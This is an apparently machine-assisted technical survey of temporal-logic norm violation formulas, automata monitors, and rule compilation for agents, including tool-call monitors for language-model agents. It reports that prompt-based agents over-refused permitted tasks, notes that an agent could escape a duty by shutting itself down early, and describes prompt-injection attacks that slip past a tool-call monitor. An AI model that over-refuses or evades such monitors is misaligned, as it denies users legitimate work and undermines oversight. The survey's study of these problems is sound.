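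In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) use a violation operator because, they argue, numbered constants cannot register two breaches of the same norm. They simulate societies in which agents must react to one another's violations. The operator belongs to an extension of CTL\* that can also refer to the past. It records the agent, the norm, the act, the time of the breach and the time from which the act counted as a violation. One version covers doing something forbidden, and the other covers failing to do something required. In their example, a visitor who drops litter on a plaza violates one norm, and that violation activates a second, which requires the visitor to pick the litter up within a few time steps or pay a fine.

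Numbered constants are less informative than these operators, but they are ordinary atomic statements. LTL can therefore include one for each norm, as long as someone defines when each constant is true.

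## Writing and detecting violation conditions in LTL

One short LTL formula can usually define when an agent has violated a single norm. Neufeld and colleagues gave such formulas for punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations in their 2024 paper on restraining bolts, a technique for training agents. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan used them again in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning), as did Neufeld and colleagues in 2026.

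### Three pairs of formulas

In the table, β is the condition that triggers the obligation, α is what the agent must bring about, and δ is the deadline.

| Obligation | Compliance formula | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: α whenever β | G(β → α) | F(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance: from β onwards, α until δ | G(β → (δ R α)) | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement: from β onwards, α at least once before δ | G(β → (α R ¬δ)) | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

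Each violation formula is the negation of the compliance formula beside it. For the achievement obligation, the steps are:

1. Start from ¬G(β → (α R ¬δ)).
2. "Not always" is "at some point not", which gives F ¬(β → (α R ¬δ)).
3. A conditional is false when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, which gives F(β ∧ ¬(α R ¬δ)).
4. By the definition of "release", ¬(α R ¬δ) is ¬α U δ, which gives F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)).

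The maintenance formula takes the same four steps, and the punctual formula needs only the first three. None of these formulas uses X, the operator whose meaning changes at the end of a finite trace, so the formulas in each pair are also negations of each other in LTLf.

The last formula appears in the papers without its inner brackets, as F(β ∧ ¬α U δ), and is easy to misread as F((β ∧ ¬α) U δ). The misread formula is equivalent to F δ, because an "until" formula is true wherever its second part is true. On that reading, every deadline that arrived would count as a violation, even if nothing had triggered the obligation.

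### What happens at the deadline

The achievement formula counts only what the agent does strictly before δ, so notifying the data officer in the state where the day ends is too late. The maintenance formula includes the deadline state, because ¬δ U ¬α is true if α fails in the same state as δ. A customer who must keep a positive balance for thirty days must therefore still have one in the state that ends the period. If a company wants to accept a notice at the deadline, it can use F(β ∧ (¬α U (δ ∧ ¬α))), which is true only if the notice is still missing in the deadline state.

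The trigger can also coincide with the deadline. Suppose the office agent sends a record without authorisation in the state where the day ends. Then ¬n U d is already true in that state, so the agent has broken its duty to notify before it had a chance to fulfil it. The formula F(β ∧ ¬α ∧ X(¬α U δ)) avoids this by evaluating ¬α U δ from the next state, which gives the agent until the end of the following day.

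A deadline can be any event. Neufeld and colleagues train agents to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts there. One of their norms requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, so if the labels recorded that event and the new score in the same state, the ghost would count as eaten too late under the formula. Their best agents for this norm violate it only about 0.06 times per game, so the labels presumably avoid this problem, but a designer who copies the formula would have to check.

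A time limit can also be a number of steps. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm without temporal logic, as a function that returns 1 for a history that violates the norm and 0 for one that complies. In one of its examples, an agent in the cleaner role must clean a river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% polluted. LTL has no numbers, so the violation of a two-step limit is written as F(β ∧ X(¬α ∧ X ¬α)), and a 20-step limit needs 20 nested uses of X.

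If the deadline never comes, ¬α U δ is never true and the agent never violates the achievement obligation. This is reasonable when the deadline is an event that may not happen, but on finite traces it means the office agent avoids a violation if its trace stops before d, for example because it has shut itself down. A designer can prevent this by making the end of the trace the deadline. In LTLf, F(β ∧ G ¬α) is true if the trigger occurred and α was false from then until the trace ended.

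### Permissions as exceptions

Nobody can violate a permission, so its violation formula would have to be false on every trace. Any contradiction, such as s ∧ ¬s, would meet this requirement. But the same contradiction would work for every other permission, so you couldn't tell from the formula what the permission allows.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore write an exception formula, which is true when the agent does something that a general rule forbids but a permission allows. If the rule forbids α when β₁ holds, its violation formula is F(α ∧ β₁). If a permission allows α when β₂ also holds, its exception formula is F(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂). In the office, a general ban on sending records has the violation formula F s, and permission to send with authorisation has the exception formula F(s ∧ a). In training, the exception cancels the penalty for the violation.

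A program has to compare the two formulas at each step, not once for the whole trace. Suppose the agent sends one record with authorisation and later sends another without it. Both F s and F(s ∧ a) are true of the trace, so cancelling one against the other would excuse the second transfer. Counting the steps at which each condition occurs gives two transfers and one exception, which correctly leaves one breach.

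Counting can give the wrong balance when permissions overlap. Suppose a second permission lets the agent send records when a court has requested them, and the agent sends a record that has both an authorisation and a court request. Counting one act of sending and two exceptions gives a balance of minus one, as if the agent had made up for a breach elsewhere. The designer can prevent this by making the exceptions' conditions mutually exclusive, or by returning to a single formula, F(s ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬c), where c stands for the court request. Either way, a person or an algorithm working from the rulebook must first establish which permissions override which prohibitions.

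### Five states in the office

To include all three kinds of obligation, suppose the company adds a rule that after an unauthorised transfer the agent must keep a log (k) until the day ends. The violation formulas for the three rules are then:

- **Ban on sending (punctual):** F(s ∧ ¬a)
- **Log (maintenance):** F(s ∧ ¬a ∧ (¬d U ¬k))
- **Notice (achievement):** F(s ∧ ¬a ∧ (¬n U d))

Nobody authorises anything on the following day. The lower rows show whether each violation is certain once the state at that position has occurred.

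| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | k | s, k | none | k | n, d, k |
| Ban violated? | no | **yes** | yes | yes | yes |
| Log rule violated? | no | no | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Notice rule violated? | no | no | no | no | **yes** |

The agent breaks the ban at position 1 by sending the record. It stops keeping the log at position 2, and starting again at position 3 does not undo that violation. The notice at position 4 is too late because it comes in the same state as the end of the day.

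An observer who knew that the day would end at position 4 could have announced the last violation as soon as position 3 passed without a notice. The formula does not specify when the day ends, so it also allows for a longer day.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) makes certainty precise by defining four verdicts for a formula on an unfinished trace. The formula is permanently satisfied or permanently violated if no continuation can change its present truth value, and temporarily satisfied or temporarily violated if some continuation can.

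The compliance formulas for all three office rules are temporarily satisfied at the start of the day and become permanently violated at the positions marked in bold. At positions 1 to 3, the notice rule has the same verdict as at position 0, although the agent now has to give notice. By contrast, a rule without a deadline, G((s ∧ ¬a) → F n), is temporarily violated from position 1 until the notice at position 4 makes it temporarily satisfied again.

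### From a formula to an automaton

To detect violations while an agent is running, a program can translate the violation formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, including one initial state and some final states. The automaton reads the trace one position at a time, and its current state and the statements true at that position determine its next state. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that is in a final state exactly when the formula is true of the trace read so far.

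The automaton for the notice rule needs three states. Let t abbreviate s ∧ ¬a, an unauthorised transfer. The table shows where the automaton goes next:

| Present state | d is true | d is false, n is true | d is false, n is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No notice due** (initial) | "violated" if t is true, otherwise "no notice due" | "no notice due" | "notice due" if t is true, otherwise "no notice due" |
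| **Notice due** | "violated" | "no notice due" | "notice due" |
| **Violated** (final) | "violated" | "violated" | "violated" |

On the five-state trace, the automaton remains in "no notice due" at position 0, moves to "notice due" at position 1, stays there through position 3, and moves to "violated" at position 4. If the agent had given notice at position 3, the automaton would have returned to "no notice due", and the end of the day would have had no effect.

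The automaton therefore distinguishes two situations that have the same verdict. "No notice due" and "notice due" are both non-final, but the second records that the agent has a duty to fulfil. We can also read the four verdicts from the automaton. A violation is permanent if the automaton can no longer reach any non-final state, as in the last row of the table.

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, store the same information in an extra atomic statement. In their example, a rescue robot that enters a room must send a message before it leaves. They split the LTL formula into rules about single steps and add an atom w, for "waiting", which stays true until the robot has sent the message. While w is true, the robot may not leave. The atom does the work of the state "notice due", so a program can check each step separately without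 rereading the trace.

### Counting repeated violations

Every violation formula in the catalogue begins with F, so once it is true of a trace, it stays true however the trace continues. The automaton therefore never leaves the "violated" state, so it cannot distinguish an agent that leaks one record from an agent that leaks ten.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore build a reset into the automaton's transitions. In 2024, they had added it as a separate mechanism. Whenever the automaton would enter a final state, the program instead counts a violation and resets it. For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton goes to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force and the agent can violate it again at the next step.

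The log rule shows why maintenance needs a different reset. Its automaton has the states "log not required", "log required" and "violated". Suppose the agent keeps no log at positions 2 and 3. After the breach at position 2, the automaton returns to "log required", so it counts another breach at position 3. If it returned to the initial state instead, it would lose the information that an unauthorised transfer had occurred at position 1, and would miss the second breach.

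The choice of reset also determines whether an achievement obligation persists after its deadline. If the automaton resets to the initial state, a missed deadline cancels the duty to notify, and a late notice doesn't change the violation count. This suits the baker who has missed the wedding. If the automaton returned to "notice due" instead, each further day until the agent gave notice would add a violation, which is closer to what the company presumably wants.

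However, the reset for maintenance obligations miscounts in two cases, because the state before a breach contains no information about what else happened at the moment of the breach:

- **The breach coincides with the deadline.** If the agent has no log running in the state where the day ends, the automaton returns to "log required", although the obligation has just expired. It then counts further violations overnight.
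- **The breach coincides with the trigger.** If the log is already off when the agent sends the record, the automaton returns to "log not required". It then misses any further breaches that day, unless the agent sends another record without authorisation.

A designer can correct both errors by choosing the next state according to the deadline. After a breach, the automaton should go to "log required" if d is false and to "log not required" if d is true.

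The notice automaton also has only one state for a pending notice, however many records the agent has leaked. One notice therefore discharges the duty for all of them, and missing the deadline counts as a single violation. If the company wants a separate notice for each record, it needs a separate automaton for each, for the same reason that each month's rent needs its own identifier.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that if a policy complies with every norm as well as any policy could, it minimises the expected number of violations, with later violations weighing less. But they count violations by how often the automata reach their final states, so any error in the reset makes the agent learn to minimise the wrong quantity.

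### Violations that no finite trace reveals

If any of the three violation formulas in the catalogue becomes true, it does so after finitely many steps. The compliance formulas are therefore safety properties, meaning that every trace that violates one of them has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the formula.

A duty without a deadline is a liveness property, which means it has no bad prefix. Its compliance formula is G(β → F α), and its violation formula is F(β ∧ G ¬α). If traces are infinite, an agent that has not yet done α may always do it later, so a monitor can never report a violation. On a finite trace, the violation becomes certain only when the trace ends.

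Preventing a violation is harder than detecting it, because by the time the automaton reaches "violated" it is too late. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study how far ahead a program must look to prevent violations. The program, called a guard, takes the history so far and returns the next states the system may enter. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it excludes every run that violates the norm and no run that complies with it.

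They prove that no guard can do this for liveness properties in general. Suppose an agent must give notice at some point and can either give it or wait at every step. The agent complies if it eventually gives notice, whether it waits three steps first or a thousand. A guard that allows every compliant run must let the agent wait at every step, so it also allows the agent to wait forever. A guard that requires notice at the first step enforces the norm, but it excludes every compliant run in which the agent waits first.

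A guard can enforce safety properties perfectly if it looks far enough ahead. In one of their examples, p must always be true, and the system can enter either of two corridors. One is safe forever. The other has no side exits and leads after three steps to a state where p is false. A guard that looks two steps ahead finds no violation in the second corridor and allows the system to enter. One step later, every continuation violates the norm, so the guard has no state left to allow. A guard that looks three steps ahead avoids the corridor. In general, the guard may need to look as far ahead as the longest path through the system that visits no state twice.

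The alternative is to list in advance every state from which a violation is unavoidable. For a norm that requires some condition to hold in every state, Alechina and colleagues compute this list in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. A guard with the list only needs to check whether the next state is on it. Computing the list requires a complete model of what the system can do, which a designer may have for a business process but rarely has for an agent on the open internet.

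If the system's state includes the state of the notice rule's automaton, the rule becomes a norm of this kind, because it then requires only that the automaton never be in "violated". If the model also includes the office clock, the list will contain the last moment before the end of the day whenever the automaton is in "notice due" and the agent has let that moment pass. A guard with the list would make the agent give notice in time.

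van Riemsdijk and colleagues deliberately do without lookahead because it takes more computation. They accept the consequence, which is that an agent can comply with every norm at each step and still arrive at a point where its norms conflict.

### Checking the actions of language models

Language model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run an external function, such as looking up a customer or issuing a refund. A sequence of tool calls is a finite trace, so LTLf formulas can be true or false of it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each proposed call against such formulas before the call takes effect.

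The atomic statements in ContrAgent are simple tests that need no language model, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many times the agent has called a tool. Each rule has two LTLf formulas, an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must fulfil if the assumption holds. In one example, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has an approval and tries to refund $50, the call permanently violates the guarantee, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor then removes the call from the trace and shows the agent which rule was involved and, where possible, what to do instead.

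Only permanent violations block a call. If an agent must send a confirmation after each refund but has no deadline, the duty is temporarily violated between the refund and the confirmation, and the agent can do other work in the meantime. When the session ends, the monitor reminds the agent of every duty still pending. If the agent does not respond, the violation becomes final. The end of the session thus serves as the deadline, so an agent cannot avoid a duty by stopping early.

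Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banks, hotels and libraries, each with a written operating procedure. They used 40 tasks per domain and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success is the share of tasks completed among those that the procedure permits, and safety is the share correctly blocked among those that it forbids:

| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
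|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The agent with the procedure in its prompt was almost as safe as the monitored one, but it refused many tasks that the procedure allowed. This got worse with longer procedures. On tasks with ten or more constraints, its success rate fell to 18%, while the monitored agent's stayed at 77% or above. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was safe only 45% of the time with the procedure in its prompt, and 98% with the monitor.

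These results are strong evidence that automata can enforce temporal rules with little overhead once the formulas exist. They are weaker evidence about writing the formulas, because Xiao and colleagues compiled their rules from the structured tree of conditions that SOPBench supplies for each procedure, whereas a company's rules are usually in prose.

A monitor of tool calls also misses anything an agent does outside them. In another test, which used attacks that hide instructions in documents the agent reads, the monitor cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across all 22 models tested, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. For example, some only made the agent write something in its reply.

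When the monitor blocks calls, it turns norms into hard constraints. The office agent could never send a record without authorisation, so its duty to notify the data officer would never arise. But the same automata can evaluate recorded traces, in which agents do break rules. Xiao and colleagues did this with τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, which scores an agent only by the final state of the database. By that measure, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at between 25% and 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain. When they also required that no attempt violate a rule, the figure was 0% in all three domains.

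An agent does not learn how to fulfil its duties from having a call blocked. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) observed agents that repeatedly tried the same blocked call. Their system keeps a list of "open duties", obligations that have been triggered but not yet fulfilled, and suggests a call that would make progress on one of them. It also prevents the agent from finishing while any duty is open, up to a limit on the number of calls. The system blocks calls that would make a violation unavoidable whatever the environment does. It computes these calls in advance, much as Alechina and colleagues compute their list of states. It tracks duties separately for each case, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not count as checking the distance to Montreal.

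Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. These figures are much lower than those for ContrAgent, but the test is harder, since the agent must finish the task as well as follow the rules every time. Compliance alone is easier to achieve. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 by checking each call with a logic solver while the model generates it. Their rules cover the order of calls and details such as the payment method for a refund. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose much less, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

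MENTOR's formulas come from manuals written in ordinary prose, unlike ContrAgent's rules for SOPBench. One language model translates the manual into LTL, another writes example traces and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements between the two. Even if the formulas match the labels on every example, they may still miss rules in the manual. When Anand and colleagues used weaker models for the translation, the agents' compliance fell.

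## Deriving violation conditions from a set of rules

The office rules have few exceptions, so their violation formulas were easy to write by hand. A real rulebook also contains definitions, priorities and exceptions to exceptions, and Governatori's objection about human reasoning matters most for these. The algorithm that Neufeld and colleagues published in 2022 uses a theorem prover to do this reasoning, and turns a set of rules in defeasible deontic logic into a compliance formula.

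### Defeasible deontic logic

A theory in this logic, as Neufeld sets it out in the dissertation, has five parts:

- **Facts** are atomic statements, or negations of them, that hold in the situation.
- **Strict rules** (→) have conclusions that always follow from their conditions.
- **Defeasible rules** (⇒) have conclusions that follow unless something blocks them.
- **Defeaters** (⇝) establish nothing and only block the opposite conclusion.
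- **A priority relation** determines which of two conflicting rules prevails.

The conditional obligation O(p|q) becomes the rule q ⇒ O(p). A constitutive norm, such as "p counts as q", becomes p → q. A strong permission can be written as the defeater q ⇝ O(p), which never makes p obligatory but blocks O(¬p), so it lifts a ban on p whenever q holds.

A conclusion can be proved defeasibly only if there is a rule for it whose conditions are all provable. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have a condition that fails or be overridden by a stronger rule that applies. An extra fact can therefore remove an obligation, whereas an extra formula in a list of LTL requirements can only exclude more traces.

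A situation contains a violation if O(p) is provable and p is not. This condition counts more situations as violations than one that requires p to be false, since a lack of proof for p is enough.

### A run with three labels

Suppose the company wants to keep customer records inside its own systems. Three labels describe the state of the office:

- m: a customer record is in an employee's private mailbox
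- v: a customer record is on a supplier's server
- a: someone has authorised the transfer

The rules use one more statement, o, meaning that a record is outside the company. No label corresponds to o, so the prover has to derive it:

- m → o and v → o: a record in either place counts as outside.
- ⇒ ¬o: otherwise, records count as inside.
- ⇒ O(¬o): records must not be outside.
- a ⇝ O(o): authorisation lifts this ban.

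The algorithm has four steps:

1. List every set of labels that could be true together. With three labels there are eight.
2. Give each set to the prover as facts, with the remaining labels as false, and compute which obligations hold.
3. If O(p) is provable for some p that is not provable itself, add the set to a list of bad states.
4. Output a formula that requires the agent never to be in any of the bad states.

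The results are as follows:

| True labels | Obligations | Is ¬o provable? | Bad state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | O(¬o) | yes | no |
| m | O(¬o) | no | **yes** |
| v | O(¬o) | no | **yes** |
| m, v | O(¬o) | no | **yes** |
| a, with or without m and v | none | irrelevant | no |

The rule ⇒ ¬o is necessary, although it looks redundant. Without it, the prover could not derive ¬o in the first row, and the algorithm would treat an office with every record in its place as a violation.

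The output is G ¬(m ∧ ¬v ∧ ¬a) ∧ G ¬(¬m ∧ v ∧ ¬a) ∧ G ¬(m ∧ v ∧ ¬a), which simplifies to G((m ∨ v) → a). Its negation, F((m ∨ v) ∧ ¬a), is the violation formula. Neither formula contains o, because the prover has replaced the definition with the labels that satisfy it.

This output corrects an error in the published formula, which describes a bad state only by the labels that are true in it. With that formula, the second row of the table would give G ¬m, which bans records from private mailboxes even when someone has authorised the transfer. A single obligation O(p|q) would give G ¬q, which forbids the condition q itself. Adding the negation of every label that is false in the state fixes this.

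If the company also permits records to leave when a court requests them (c), the drafter adds one defeater, c ⇝ O(o), and runs the algorithm again. The new output is G((m ∨ v) → (a ∨ c)). The prover makes the kind of change that somebody had to make by hand when the Privacy Act gained a section on consent.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper states that the output is a compliance formula for the whole set of rules, provided that the rules mention only labels or statements that constitutive norms define from labels. With the corrected formula, the proof works in both directions:

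- If a trace breaks a rule, it contains a state where some O(p) is provable and p is not. The algorithm has examined that state's set of labels and listed it as bad, so the formula is false of the trace.
- If the formula is false of a trace, some state on the trace has exactly the labels of a bad state. The prover found an unfulfilled obligation for those labels, so the trace breaks a rule.

The second direction fails for the published formula because a lawful state can contain every label that is true in a bad state, plus one that makes it lawful.

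The proof requires that a state's labels alone determine whether it contains a violation. This is true of punctual obligations, but not of duties with deadlines, where whether a state contains a violation depends on what happened earlier.

The number of label sets doubles with each new label, so the algorithm's running time is exponential. Twenty labels give about a million sets, and forty give about a trillion. Checking each set is fast because the prover's running time grows linearly with the size of the theory. The designer needs to run the algorithm only once, before training, and can leave out labels irrelevant to the rules. But if the rules change, the designer has to run it again and retrain or reconfigure the agent.

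The alternative is to consult the rules while the agent acts. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is forbidden unless a sign is green. When the planner discarded pushes that it predicted would break the rules, the cube stayed out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as without the rules. Adding a safety margin for errors in the predicted position raised this to 88.7%. The researchers could also add a new rule during a run.

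The experiment also exposed a problem that compiling the rules in advance would not solve. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" can refer to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint, and the choice greatly affected how often the robot complied. Theorem 2 takes the labels as given, so it cannot resolve such ambiguities.

### Norms about actions

Many norms are about actions, which state labels leave out. Suppose a car must stop at red lights. At a red light, the prover can derive O(stop) but not "stop", so the first algorithm treats every red light as a violation. The algorithm can also miss violations. If drinking while driving is banned, it does not list a driving state as bad, because driving alone is lawful, even though the agent could break the ban there by drinking.

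A second algorithm therefore goes through every combination of a label set and an action, adds the action to the facts, and queries the prover again:

- If the state was on the bad list but the action fulfils every obligation, the algorithm removes the state from the list and records the action as mandatory there.
- If the state was not on the list but the action leaves an obligation unfulfilled, the algorithm records the action as prohibited there.

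The designer still cannot refer to actions in the formula, so has to describe each one by a condition that holds before it and one that holds after it. Drinking, for instance, becomes "sober now, not sober next". The ban on drinking while driving is then G(driving → ¬(sober ∧ X ¬sober)).

Neufeld gives two requirements for reliably translating an action into a pair of conditions, one on the current state and one on the next. Each action needs its own pair, and the pair must hold whenever the agent performs the action. Sounding a car horn can fail both requirements. An agent must sound the horn if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane, and one might translate this action as "swerving now, not swerving next". But the driver may correct course while the agent does nothing, so the pair can hold without the horn, or may keep swerving despite the horn, so the pair can fail to hold with it.

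The algorithm also mishandles duties that more than one action could fulfil. It removes a state from the bad list at the first action that works, and it records mandatory actions only for states still on that list. The formula therefore requires the state change produced by whichever working action the designer listed first, even if another action would have been just as good.

Both problems disappear if the trace records actions as labels, as in the later work on restraining bolts. The first algorithm then handles actions too, although a training method that uses only state labels would have to change.

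### The environmentally friendly merchant

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the algorithms with a game they created. A merchant crosses a forest to reach a market, and earns rewards for extracting wood from trees and ore from rocks, for picking these up, and for delivering them. The environmentally friendly version adds the following rules:

- The merchant must be environmentally friendly, and counts as friendly unless there is evidence to the contrary.
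- Deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly.
- Picking up wood counts as deforestation.
- As an exception, the merchant may pick up wood if it is not carrying any.

The game has 29 labels, which would give more than 500 million sets. These rules mention only two of them, "wood" (there is wood in the merchant's cell) and "carrying" (the merchant has wood already), so four sets are enough. Picking up wood becomes a change from "wood" to "collected", a label that is true just after the merchant has picked something up. In slightly simplified form, the output is:

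G((wood ∧ carrying) → ¬X collected)

So a merchant that has wood is forbidden to pick up more. The prover derived this condition by combining all four rules, and no single rule contains it.

On the best route that satisfies the formula, the merchant arrives at the market with one piece of wood, but it still cuts wood from other trees and leaves it on the ground because extraction alone earns a small reward. Neufeld and colleagues therefore add two rules: extracting wood from a tree also counts as deforestation, and permission to pick up wood implies permission to extract it. Section 3 of the Privacy Act likewise makes one permission depend on another. A defeater cannot represent this dependence, because it establishes no conclusion that another rule could use. In the dissertation, Neufeld adds a permission operator P so that one rule can derive P(pick up) and the next can derive P(extract)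 from it.

The formula now has a second part, in which "tree" means that there is a tree in the merchant's cell:

G((tree ∧ carrying) → ¬X wood)

With both parts in force, the merchant takes wood from one tree and leaves the others standing.

But the second part also forbids steps that no rule forbids. Suppose the merchant is carrying wood in a cell with a tree, and there is already wood on the ground in the next cell. If the merchant walks there, "tree" is true now and "wood" is true next, just as if it had cut wood from the tree, so the formula forbids the step.

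Neufeld and colleagues picked the compliant routes by hand because the software for enforcing such formulas on a learning agent was still in development. These routes match the ones an agent took when a theorem prover filtered its options at every step. The match is good evidence that the formulas capture the rules on this map, but it does not show whether an agent can learn from them. The game's other set of rules, for a pacifist merchant, reveals a separate weakness in handling duties that arise after a breach.

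### From written policies to rules

Someone still has to write the algorithm's input rules in defeasible deontic logic. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of legislation a day. They had language models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code on customer complaints, and compared the results with 52 rules written by human experts. In the most precise run, 81% of the model's rules fully matched an expert's rule, but they covered only 56% of the experts' rules. The best coverage in any run was 69%. Some of the mismatches were extra rules that the legal text supports, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o and o3, are now well behind the state of the art.

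Some omissions do more damage than these percentages show. The code allows a supplier to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain clauses. One translation contained a permission for each case but left out the general ban on closing complaints. The synthesis algorithm would find no bad states from permissions alone, so its formula would let an agent close any complaint.

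Human experts are also an uncertain standard, because they can disagree about what a rule means. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. The coders agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules when they worked independently, and of between 26% and 53% after they settled on a common vocabulary. Theorem 2 guarantees that a formula fits the encoded rules, but two careful coders may give the algorithm different rules for the same provisions.

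*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translates the rules in 81 pages of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology into constraints on the institute's data. A small language model, Mistral 7B, classifies each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or not a rule, and then writes each rule as a deontic formula. A program without a language model converts each formula into a constraint.

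| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding rules | 443 rules from 1,663 sentences |
| Classifying them | 86.9% correct |
| Writing a valid formula | 351 of 443 rules (79.2%) |
| Judging test records with the constraints | precision 98%, recall 78% (69 constraints) |

The model was least accurate on permissions. It classified 290 of 308 obligations correctly but only 49 of 75 permissions, and it misclassified 22 permissions as obligations. In a set of lease contracts it identified almost no permissions, because leases use "shall be entitled to" for what a tenant may do, and the model treated "shall" as a marker of obligation. Such errors are serious for rules with exceptions, since many exceptions are permissions.

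The model also tends to invent names for the things that rules mention. When Kaewsawee and colleagues made it choose from a fixed vocabulary, the number of rules with the correct name rose from 1 to 11 out of 15 in a test on European data protection law. PolicyKG records when one rule overrides another, which it did 12 times for the institute's policies, but leaves defeasible reasoning about these exceptions to future work. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* presents an algorithm that extracts exceptions from advisers' decisions, because finding them by hand can be even harder than writing the norms.

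*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) uses a language model to compile an in-car assistant's written policy once, then checks every proposed action against the result. One rule requires the assistant to close all windows that are more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the compiled program requires the assistant to close the first two. On 30 test tasks, the assistant completed 80% in at least one of three attempts, compared with 67% for the baseline, and 53% in all three attempts, compared with 50%. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to tasks that no compiled rule covers.

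Designers can look for such gaps before they deploy an agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking both that every requirement in the text has a rule and that the text justifies every rule. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model translates a policy into a formal specification, then writes a checking program and a proof in the language Lean that the program fits the specification. The proof does not cover the translation, so if the model misreads a sentence, it can still write a program that is proved correct for the wrong rule. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) checks the translation step by having a model translate each rule back into English and compare it with the original sentence. A person then reviews the flagged rules before the policy takes effect.

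## Duties that arise from violations, and rules that conflict

Contrary-to-duty obligations, like the office agent's duty to notify the data officer after an unauthorised transfer, are common. People who hurt a friend should apologise, and borrowers who return a book late should pay the fine. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot express such duties.

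### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's example is about a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let h mean that Jones goes to help, and t that he tells the neighbours he is coming. The most direct translation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is O(h), O(h → t), ¬h → O(¬t) and ¬h. In standard deontic logic these formulas contradict each other:

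1. By axiom K, O(h → t) gives O(h) → O(t).
2. O(h) is true, so O(t) is true.
3. ¬h and ¬h → O(¬t) give O(¬t).
4. Axiom D rules out O(t) together with O(¬t).

In the second formula O applies to the whole conditional, and in the third it applies only to the "then" part. Giving both the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If O applies to the whole conditional in both, the third becomes O(¬h → ¬t), which follows from O(h) because ¬h → ¬t is true wherever h is. If O applies only to the "then" part in both, the second becomes h → O(t), which follows from ¬h because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.

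Dropping axiom D does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that O(t) and O(¬t) would both still follow, although the four sentences do not seem to put Jones in a dilemma. O(t) and O(¬t) together imply O(t ∧ ¬t), and since a contradiction entails every statement, everything would be obligatory.

The office rules avoid the contradiction but have a related problem, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity. Leaving authorisation aside, the rules are O(¬s) and s → O(n). Once the agent has sent a record, O(¬s) and O(n) are both true, and in standard deontic logic they imply O(¬s ∧ n). This gives the agent a single duty to send no record and to give notice of having sent one.

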